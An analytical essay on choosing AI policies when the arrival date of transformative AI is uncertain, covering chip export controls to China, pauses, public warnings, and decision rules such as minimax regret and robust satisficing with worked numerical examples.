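The value of labour statistics depends on how fast jobs disappear. Sarma and colleagues say that governments can base labour policies on measured changes in employment, wages and productivity, provided the disruption unfolds over years. It might unfold that slowly on the 2035 timeline, and good statistics would show which workers needed help. On the 2050 timeline, the statistics would still be useful for ordinary economic policy. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 and quickly takes over a wide range of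 office work, they may mainly confirm job losses that the affected workers already know about.

Unemployment figures were useful to the Bank of England because it could act on them at its next meeting, but a labour ministry usually can't move that fast. Sarma and colleagues note that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, and they want governments to build those systems before the job losses appear. A government with limited money might do better to start building them with its existing statistics than to wait for more detailed ones.

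There is little evidence on AI itself. In early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, AI was making some workers more productive but had no visible effect on aggregate economic statistics. The effects may have been small, or the statistics may have been too coarse to detect them. Better monitoring would help show which is true, and this is probably the best argument for funding it now.

### Why "no regret" usually means "low regret"

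All three actions probably do some good on all three timelines, at least if governments and companies carry them out competently. But a government that pays for one has less money and time for the others.

Suppose a funder can support only one of four projects. The invented scores below show how much good each would do after subtracting its cost. Training new researchers scores best if advanced AI arrives late. This fits Ord's (2026) argument in *Broad Timelines* that slow investments, such as foundational research, often have more leverage when they have longer to mature.

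| Project | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws in critical software | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Train new researchers | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Expand the testing body | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Improve economic statistics | 5 | 20 | 15 |

The testing body does good on every timeline but is the best choice on none. Its regret is 30, 5 and 50, so "no-regret" is the wrong name for it. It may still be a sensible choice, because its largest regret of 50 is lower than that of any other project: 60 for training researchers, 75 for the statistics and 80 for fixing software. Better statistics also do good on every timeline, yet the testing body beats them on all three, so a government that can afford only one should never pick the statistics. Advocates could truthfully call both projects no-regret actions. (A government willing to put probabilities on the three dates could instead divide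 its money in proportion to what it expects, but then it is relying on a forecast again.)

Winter and Bullock think money should hardly matter. If there is a real chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they argue, even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is easily worth its cost. This is a decent argument for a much larger budget, but it doesn't help in choosing between measures because it justifies nearly all of them. A larger budget also wouldn't give Congress more time. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills, on all subjects, that became law in 2023. Fist and colleagues address eight of their 23 recommendations at least partly to Congress. A senator who spends a year getting one of them passed may have no chance to pass another before the next election.

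In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage complains that companies started pushing harder on defence against AI-assisted hacking only in early 2026, and could have achieved more if they had started earlier. Waiting until someone has ranked every possible use of funding would cause further delay.

### What agreement is worth

An action may get done even if it is nobody's first choice. Kokotajlo and Narayanan can both support audits without agreeing on when AI will transform the world, so legislators who trust either of them can vote for the same bill. Such a law is also less likely to lose supporters when forecasts change, as Kokotajlo's did more than once within a year. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, similarly hope to turn polarised arguments about AI into work on concrete strategies.

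If people who expect superintelligence within a decade and people who expect slow change recommend the same audits, the recommendation probably doesn't depend on the assumptions that divide them. It could still depend on an assumption they share, such as that auditors will be competent enough to find dangerous behaviour. Audits would also produce information about how fast AI is improving, which might eventually help the two groups settle their disagreement.

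But the joint article was easier to agree on because it has no budget or order of priority, so nobody had to give anything up. Broad support for testing did not protect CAISI. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock observed that hardly anyone publicly opposed more investment in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for it, and the Trump administration's AI plan had a section on it. Two months later the same administration stopped CAISI from publishing its results.

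## Chip export controls: a policy whose value may depend on the timeline

The low-regret list by Fist and colleagues includes tighter controls on chip exports to China. If a government restricts these exports too early, it may help create the rival industry it wanted to hold back, and could end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Most of the other items carry a different risk; expanding a government testing body too early, for example, wastes some money.

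### Four years of restrictions

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export agency, released its first broad controls on sales of such chips to China. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists their targets as advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own.

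Officials then spent several years closing gaps. In October 2023 they began requiring licences for chip sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going (summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

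The United States has also loosened its controls. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

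Ten months later the Bureau tightened the rules again, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies from China or another embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary thinks chips sold there are unusually likely to end up somewhere else.

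These are size-based rules, and none of them mentions when transformative AI might arrive. Their value may depend on it all the same.

### How the lead could shrink or reverse

Ord suggests that by 2035 the controls "may well have backfired". The argument has several steps:

1. Chinese companies can't buy the best chips, so the United States has a larger lead in computing power than it would otherwise have.
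2. Those companies buy Chinese chips instead, which gives Chinese chipmakers revenue and customers who find the faults in their products.
3. Chipmakers improve with practice, so the Chinese industry becomes better than it would have been if its customers had kept buying from Nvidia.
4. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States still has its lead. If it arrives in 2035, Chinese firms will have had 13 years to catch up, and the lead may have disappeared or reversed.

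According to Ord, the White House knew about this possibility when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. He adds that China may invade Taiwan by 2035, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips. In that case, a strong Chinese chip industry would matter even more.

The third step compares China under the controls with a China that could still buy American chips, so a flourishing Chinese chip industry in 2035 would not by itself show that the controls had failed. The industry's extra output would have to outweigh all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought by then. A weaker version of the argument does not require that much extra output, because if Chinese companies had stayed dependent on Nvidia, the United States could have cut them off when it mattered most.

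### The size of the lead

The near-term effect is easier to see. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. On paper, its output would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia's would match 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

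Chinese companies also use imported chips, so their share of the world's computing power is larger than Huawei's output suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. For comparison, the computing equipment at Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

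The controls have leaked badly, but they still seem to have made a large difference. Without access to the most advanced chipmaking machines, China's leading manufacturer can't pack transistors nearly as densely as TSMC can. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half use slower memory that suits only some tasks. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

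### What Chinese chipmakers have built so far

There is also evidence for the second half of Ord's argument. Huawei's output of AI chips has nearly doubled in a year, from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch cites estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect a near-complete shift away from American suppliers. Epoch also thinks the controls could help Huawei improve the software that has made its chips so hard to use, by moving more work onto those chips.

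Some of the growth has other causes. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times what it was a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, presents results like these as a sign that US controls are speeding up self-sufficiency, but CXMT's chief executive credited higher output and a worldwide memory shortage that had raised prices. Capacity plans can also slip. Epoch's 2026 figures assume enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for 240,000 Huawei chips, yet *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making it in volume.

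People who disagree about whether China is catching up are often looking at different measures. Feith, who defends the controls, says that China's chips are falling further behind, and he is right about individual chips. Epoch expects Nvidia's per-chip advantage to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027. But the gap in total computing power produced is narrowing. Counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 but would produce about 100 times as much in 2028, because Huawei will be able to make many more chips.

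If the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's kept halving every two years, Huawei's output would rise from 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 to about 11% in 2035. Epoch also considers a much more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, in which Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030, so the same-year figure would be lower. If it were 10%, the same pace would take it to a little over half by 2035.

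These crude extrapolations suggest that the lead is more likely to shrink by 2035 than to reverse. A reversal would probably require a breakthrough. One commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance of China overtaking the United States after 2030 if its engineers master the most advanced chipmaking machines while American data centres run short of electricity. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions of those machines before 2030. Huawei plans to work around the lack of them by stacking layers of circuitry, but this won't reach its AI chips until 2030, so there is little evidence yet to judge the plan by.

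### Why the controls might help on a long timeline too

Supporters of the controls mostly reject the claim that losing imports strengthens China's chip industry. The Institute for Progress argues that the Chinese government would create demand for domestic chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. If so, selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to discourage Huawei. The institute also says that Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, because the controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production.

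Controls on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for them to serve those customers. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger against chip controls alone than against both together. The equipment controls also encourage Chinese engineers to build their own machines, but those machines have taken longer to develop than the chips.

Relaxing the controls would also have an immediate drawback. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could use those chips to improve their models and to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones, and both advantages might last.

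I̶t is harder to say how much any of this is worth.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government decides, after hearing all this, that the controls are worth +10 if transformative AI comes soon and −4 if it comes late. Both numbers are invented, and they also include a judgement that an American lead is good for the world. If p is the probability that AI comes soon, the probability that it comes late is 1 − p, and the expected value of the controls is:

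10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This is positive only if p is greater than 4/14, or about 29%. For any policy that gains G in one case and loses L in the other, the break-even probability is L ÷ (G + L).

People with different timelines will therefore reach different decisions even if they agree about everything else. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which makes the controls worth −1.2. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance for dates before 2028, which makes the controls worth between +0.9 and +5.1.

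The answer also depends on what counts as "soon". Here it means before the American lead disappears, so the cut-off depends on a forecast about Chinese factories. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038. A straight line between those points gives about 37% by 2035. If the lead lasts until 2035 instead of 2031, the same person with the same AI timeline should value the controls at +1.2 and support them.

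The size of the possible harm matters just as much. If the late outcome is −1, the break-even probability falls to 9%, and if it is −10, it rises to 50%. If the controls do no harm on a long timeline, as the Institute for Progress argues, they are a no-regret action whatever the probability, at least if they are worth what they cost to enforce.

A trigger doesn't remove the need for this judgement. If the government waited for a sign that transformative AI was close before restricting exports, Chinese companies would keep the chips they had already bought, and could buy more as the sign approached. Chinese firms similarly stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one or two million of Huawei's AI chips. The government can't avoid the judgement by sticking to a list of safe actions either. Leaving the controls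 off that list means giving up the +10 if transformative AI comes soon, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely enough.

### Pausing early or late

The timing of a pause in AI development raises a similar problem. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea that companies should commit to specific safety measures if their models reach dangerous levels of ability, thinks in hindsight that a global pause that year would have been worse than one closer to when models become dangerous. He thinks it would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and researchers would have lost opportunities to study stronger models and learn how to make them safe.

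A critic who replied to him agreed that a short pause in 2023 would not have been much use on its own, but would have supported it mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. The critic thought the ideal time to pause would be when models reach roughly the level of ability that the critic expected in early 2027. But governments were nowhere near able to coordinate a pause that soon, so the critic argued that campaigners should ask for one as early as possible.

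Both would prefer a pause when models are more dangerous than they were in 2023, but they differ over whether an early pause would be good practice. Suppose an early pause loses research worth 2 units, and a well-timed later pause is worth 20. The early pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the later one by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody has good evidence on how much it would raise that chance, because no government has tried a pause. Karnofsky points out that political support for slowing AI has been weaker than many people hoped, which counts against waiting for the perfect moment but also against the idea that a pause was achievable in 2023.

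An early pause could even make a later one less likely. If six months passed and nothing alarming happened, opponents would have an easy argument against trying it again.

### Warnings that come too early

People who warn the public about AI run that risk more directly. A frightening warning may persuade governments to prepare in time if transformative AI is close, but if it is 15 years away, those who gave the warning may have lost their audience by the time they need it. Ord thinks that people working on catastrophic risks could find their ideas discredited by 2035 simply because the effects they talked about had not yet appeared. He therefore advises them to be less willing to say things that would look foolish on a long timeline.

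Part of the trouble is that a good warning about an unlikely event usually looks wrong afterward. If transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, it probably won't arrive in that time. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should still prepare, and should keep listening to the volcanologist if it doesn't erupt. Naming a single year makes a warning even more likely to look wrong. Ord notes that *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate how events might go, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He expects some people to dismiss its authors when 2027 comes.

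Unlike export controls, warnings can be redesigned to do less damage if AI comes late. A campaigner can give a range of dates, or say what evidence would change their mind. But a minister is less likely to act on a warning that AI may come next year or may come in 2050.

### Losing the benefit or doing harm

Many actions lose value on one timeline without becoming harmful. If transformative AI arrives too soon for newly trained researchers to help, whoever funded their training loses only money and time. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book's expected benefit falls by about a fifth, which isn't enough to remove a good reason for writing it.

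Such actions also have a break-even probability, but it is often low. A training programme that costs 1 and produces a benefit of 10 if it has time to work is worth funding as long as the chance of having enough time is above 10%. Most forecasters who disagree about AI could agree to that. With export controls or an early pause, the loss can be much larger than the budget, so the break-even probability may fall in the middle of the forecasters' range of estimates.

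The two kinds of action also call for different hedges. A funder unsure about timelines can divide money between training researchers and fixing software, and some of it will do good whichever date is right. Weakening a policy that might backfire doesn't work in the same way. If chip controls at half strength are worth +5 soon and −2 late, the break-even probability is still 29%. The government would do better to look for a second policy that limits the harm from the first. Controls on chipmaking equipment may do this by slowing the industry that the chip controls encourage.

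## The probabilities hidden in a choice made without a forecast

A government deciding on export controls has to judge whether the probability of transformative AI arriving early is above the break-even probability. Many officials would rather not make that judgement, because forecasters disagree so much. Decision theorists have rules for choosing a policy without any probabilities. An invented example shows how the best-known rule works and how it still ends up depending on a forecast.

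### A choice between three policies

Suppose a government has enough money and political support for only one of three policies. Policy A is a set of emergency measures that start now, such as compulsory testing and strict security at every leading AI company. Policy B is a trigger-based version of the same measures, which officials prepare but bring into force only when models reach a stated ability. Policy C is to build institutions slowly by training researchers, founding a regulator and negotiating treaties. Transformative AI may arrive on a short timeline (before January 2029), a middle one (between then and January 2037) or a long one (after that). The scores below, all made up, show how much good each policy does.

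| Policy | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency measures now | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| B: trigger-based policy | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| C: slow institution-building | 5 | 50 | 90 |

Emergency measures do little good on the long timeline because companies and voters lose patience with them years before they matter. The trigger-based policy does only half as well as A on the short timeline because models reach the trigger before officials have finished preparing.

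The best available scores are 60, 70 and 90. Subtracting each policy's score from the best one in the same column gives its regret:

| Policy | Short | Middle | Long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in 1951. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B, and using it doesn't require estimating any probabilities.

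Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Maximin also favours B here, but it can let one hopeless scenario determine the choice. Suppose the government adds a scenario in which a world war ruins most of the work, leaving scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Maximin now favours C, which scores one point more than B in the war but 25 fewer on the short timeline and 20 fewer on the middle one. The war hardly matters under minimax regret, because no policy's regret in it is more than 2.

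*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as one reason planners like minimax regret. Another is that it gives a public body a clear procedure to follow, which protects it from accusations of favouritism when its decision makes some companies richer than others.

### Which forecasts favour each policy

Someone who did have a forecast could calculate expected values, as in the export-control example, and choose the policy with the highest. Write p(short), p(middle) and p(long) for the three probabilities. B has a higher expected value than A when:

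30 p(short) + 70 p(middle) + 60 p(long) > 60 p(short) + 40 p(middle) + 10 p(long)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so p(middle) can be replaced with 1 − p(short) − p(long). The condition then simplifies to:

p(short) < 0.5 + p(long)/3

The same steps show that B has a higher expected value than C when:

p(long) < 0.4 + 0.1 p(short)

If the long timeline has a 20% probability, for example, B beats A as long as the short timeline's probability is below about 57%. If the short timeline has a 20% probability, B beats C as long as the long timeline's probability is below 42%.

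If all possible combinations of the three probabilities count equally, B is best for about 49% of them, C for 33% and A for 19%. But real forecasts are not spread evenly over these combinations.

Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, made by early 2026, by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. That puts 28% on the short timeline, 48% on the middle one and 24% on the long one. With these probabilities, the expected values are 38 for A, 56 for B and 47 for C, so B is best.

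Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, which gives probabilities of roughly 10%, 35% and 55%. With those figures, A is worth 26, B 61 and C 68, so Ord should choose C. So should the typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who gave strictly defined AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project's November range went up to a 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. Anyone who believes the top of that range should choose A, however they divide the remaining 35%.

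The comparison is rough because these forecasters don't all define advanced AI the same way, but each of the three policies is best under at least one of their forecasts. A government that chooses B doesn't need an exact forecast, but B is the best choice only if the truth falls within a certain range, and several serious forecasters think it falls outside that range.

### The scenarios that decide the result

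B does best on the middle timeline, but minimax regret would still pick B if the government deleted that column. B's largest regrets are on the short and long timelines, and the regrets on those two timelines determine the choice.

Manski notes that choosing by minimax regret can be the same as choosing by expected value under a particular worst-case forecast. In this example, that forecast makes even the best policy's expected regret as high as possible. Hardly anyone who studies AI believes this forecast, which gives the middle timeline no chance, the short one between 55% and 62%, and the long one the rest.

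Deleting the short timeline changes the choice to C, because C's largest regret is then 20, compared with 30 for B and 80 for A. An official might leave that timeline out because it sounds far-fetched, or to avoid ridicule from a colleague in the finance ministry. Either way, the official has given it a probability of zero, perhaps without noticing.

Britain's electricity planners have run into this problem. Every year the grid operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter, weighing the cost of power stations against the cost of blackouts. For the winter of 2019–20 it applied minimax regret to five main scenarios and 14 variations. Anderson and Zachary found that the answer, 47.8 gigawatts, depended only on the two most extreme of these 19 scenarios.

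They also proved that when planners choose a single quantity and the costs behave smoothly enough, at most two scenarios determine the result. When planners choose several quantities, the maximum is one more than the number of quantities. Planners avoid arguing about probabilities, but they need to be very careful about which extreme scenarios they include. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel raised concerns about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

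### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret also depends on the other policies on the list. Suppose someone proposes policy D, which puts the whole budget into a research institute that will produce nothing useful for decades. It scores 0 on the short timeline, 0 on the middle one and 130 on the long one. The best available score on the long timeline is now 130 instead of 90, so the regret of A, B and C there rises by 40:

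| Policy | Short | Middle | Long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

With D added, the rule picks C, even though nobody chooses D and adding it doesn't change how much good B or C does.

The original choice of B also depended on which options were compared. B wins when all three are on the list, but C beats each of the others separately. If the government withdraws A, the best score on the short timeline falls from 60 to 30. C's largest regret then drops to 25 while B's stays at 30, so C wins. When only A and C are compared, C wins with a largest regret of 55 against A's 80.

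An advocate can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a policy is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed option can make it the winner. Supporters of emergency measures might propose a crash programme that scores 140 on the short timeline and nothing on the others. Adding this programme to the original three policies raises B's largest regret to 110 and C's to 135. A's stays at 80 and the crash programme's own is 90, so A wins. The danger is greatest when the companies that will profit from a decision also propose the options.

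Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each policy with the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, so that a single extreme score has less influence. This helps, but not always enough, since C still narrowly beats B by this measure when D is on the list.

Expected value doesn't have this problem. Adding D might lead someone to choose D, but it can't change how B compares with C. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered the dependence on unchosen options a very serious objection to minimax regret. Manski replies that breaking a consistency rule isn't a fault in itself, and that what matters is whether people end up worse off. If minimax regret produces a single winner, that winner is never dominated, meaning no other option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a government choosing between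 B and C, since neither dominates the other.

Combining the regrets differently won't help much either. Anderson and Zachary show that, under fairly mild conditions, any regret-based rule that is unaffected by irrelevant options is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. A planner who measures policies by regret therefore has to either let options like D influence the choice or accept that the choice implicitly relies on probabilities.

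### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, had found a more general connection in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). He considered the class of all decision rules that are optimal for some set of probabilities. He showed that, under certain conditions, for any rule outside this class there is one inside it that does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be, so a planner gains nothing by looking outside the class.

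When the number of scenarios is finite, a geometric picture explains why:

1. Treat each policy's three scores as the coordinates of a point in space. B, for example, is at (30, 70, 60).
2. Add every possible mixture of policies. Tossing a coin between A and C gives expected scores of 32.5, 45 and 50, which is the point halfway between them. All the mixtures together form a solid shape with flat faces.
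3. If no policy or mixture dominates a given policy, its point lies on the outer surface of the shape, on the side where scores are high.
4. A flat board can rest against the shape at that point, and the angle of the board corresponds to three weights, one for each timeline. None of the weights has to be negative, because the policy is undominated.
5. Divide the weights by their sum and they become probabilities. With these probabilities, no other policy has a higher expected score.

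B sits at a corner of the shape, so the board can rest there at many angles, each corresponding to a forecast that favours B.

The theorem depends on including mixtures of the options. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. The first option costs 4, 3 and 3, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks the first because its largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for each of the others. Yet no set of probabilities makes the first option the cheapest on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because tossing a coin between the other two gives expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than the first option's in every scenario. A planner who applies minimax regret without considering mixtures can therefore choose a policy that no forecast would justify.

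The theorem is also weaker when there are infinitely many possibilities. Duanmu and Roy (2016) describe the standard counterexample in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. Suppose a scientist averages several measurements, each with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value could be any number and the penalty is the square of the error, no other method dominates the average. But the average isn't optimal for any probability distribution over the true value. It is the limit of a series of methods, each optimal for a wider distribution than the last.

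A table with three timelines doesn't have this complication. Officials who choose B may have no forecast in mind, but a critic can still ask them whether any forecast under which B does the most good on average is reasonable. If none is, another policy would do more good on average.

### Good enough in most futures

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making, which starts from candidate policies and searches for the conditions in which they fail, tend to recommend a different rule. This rule, called robust satisficing, is to choose the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examined whether it really avoids probabilities.

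The width of a range is hard to measure. Suppose the government decides that a score of 40 is acceptable. A reaches it on the short and middle timelines, while B and C reach it on the middle and long ones, so all three pass in two futures out of three. If an analyst then splits the short timeline into 2027 and 2028, with the same scores in both, A passes in three futures out of four and wins. Counting futures this way has the same effect as giving each one equal probability. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to escape when the list consists of possible futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

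Mogensen and Thorstad are more hopeful about a version that counts forecasts. The planner collects every set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out and picks the policy with an acceptable expected value under the largest share of them. A sceptic can reply that counting all forecasts equally is itself a forecast. For example, averaging over every possible set of probabilities gives each of the three timelines a probability of one third. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the evidence may be too vague for any forecast in the collection to be correct, in which case the weight on a forecast isn't the probability that it is correct. They admit that this answer doesn't suit everyone in the field, since many researchers describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist.

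Instead of settling for an acceptable policy, a planner could look for the one that is best under the most forecasts, as Martin Starr proposed in 1966. By that standard, B wins the worked example with 49% of the possible combinations. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule to an election in which each forecast votes for its favourite policy. If officials write two nearly identical versions of B, each might get about 24% of the vote, and C would win with 33%. Robust satisficing is more like an election in which voters can approve of as many candidates as they like. If one version of B is acceptable under a forecast, the other generally will be too, so having two versions doesn't put B at a disadvantage.

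This works only if the standard for approval is fixed. In Robust Decision Making studies, a policy usually counts as acceptable when its regret is small, and regret depends on which other policies are being compared. If the government accepts regrets of up to 30, B passes on all three timelines. Once D is proposed, B passes on only two and ties with A. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If the planet became too hot for life and nobody could have prevented it, that would still be a catastrophe, even though every policy's regret would be zero.

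They also point out that robust satisficing is too new to have much of a track record, and that it is mainly used for decisions whose results will take decades to appear. There is little evidence that it has led to better decisions, so anyone who recommends it for AI is relying mostly on the arguments for it.

### Asking what odds would justify a policy

In practice, Robust Decision Making often introduces explicit probabilities at the end. Analysts identify the conditions under which a policy is worthwhile, calculate the break-even probability of those conditions, and then check whether the evidence suggests they are that likely.

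In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) examined whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen a terminal against extreme flooding at its next upgrade, which would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. They simulated 500 combinations of the most uncertain factors, and strengthening was worth the money in 173 of them. They found that it mostly paid off when three things happened together: the sea rose unusually fast and soon, storms and tides pushed the water further above its average level, and the terminal stayed in use for at least 50 years.

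Strengthening was worthwhile if this combination had a probability of at least 7%. The analysts turned to the scientific projections only after finding this threshold. The combination implied a sea-level rise of about two metres by 2100, at the high end of the projections, which suggested that its probability was below 7%. The port could decide without agreeing on a single sea-level forecast.

Even the 7% contained a hidden assumption, because Sriver and colleagues calculated it by averaging the savings within each group of simulations, giving each simulation equal weight. They acknowledged this and explained that if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others, the required probability would be higher and the case for strengthening weaker. This is a good way to handle an assumption that analysts can't avoid.

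Defenders of the method can reply to the charge of hidden probabilities that people can agree on a region of probabilities more easily than on exact numbers. Suppose one minister thinks the short, middle and long timelines have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another thinks they have 10%, 55% and 35%. Both forecasts favour B. So does any weighted average of the two, because the region that favours B is convex. Lempert, Groves and Fischbach (2013), in *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?*, add the ethical concern that the most common kinds of quantitative analysis may not help people reason well about what is right when they face deep uncertainty and have competing values.

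The reply is convincing when most serious forecasts fall well inside one region. With the scores in this example, the published AI forecasts fall in all three regions, so the ministers would still have to argue about probabilities, but they would know which disagreements affect the choice. If someone gives the long timeline a probability of 25%, their choice is the same whether they give the short one 15% or 30%. Raising the long timeline's probability from 35% to 50% changes the choice from B to C.

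The region also depends on the scores, which contain forecasts of their own. Levi describes a similar problem in climate policy in *How Can We Cope With Deep Climate Uncertainty?* Planners who worry about severe warming tend to favour an immediate switch to zero-carbon energy. This protects against uncertainty about the climate, but its success depends on politics, which is also uncertain. If voters reject such a disruptive policy, or the switch comes slowly, the country may be left burning coal when a more modest plan would have cut emissions substantially.

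Trigger-based AI policies have the same weakness. B's score of 30 on the short timeline assumes that officials will notice when models reach the trigger and will then act. If they don't, and B scores 0, its largest regret rises to 60 and C becomes the minimax-regret choice. With the long timeline's probability at 20%, B would then have a higher expected value than A only if p(short) were below about 38%, instead of 57%.

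### Stating a broad forecast openly

Ord would start with a probability distribution broad enough to reflect how little anyone knows. So many well-informed people from different fields disagree about AI timelines that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume most of their peers are wrong. Experts are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

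A broad forecast still has to change when the evidence does. Ord's forecast gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, but it came out before the signs of faster progress that led Kokotajlo and his colleagues, in November, to move their dates earlier. Someone who accepts the argument for a broad forecast could now reasonably put that chance above 10%.

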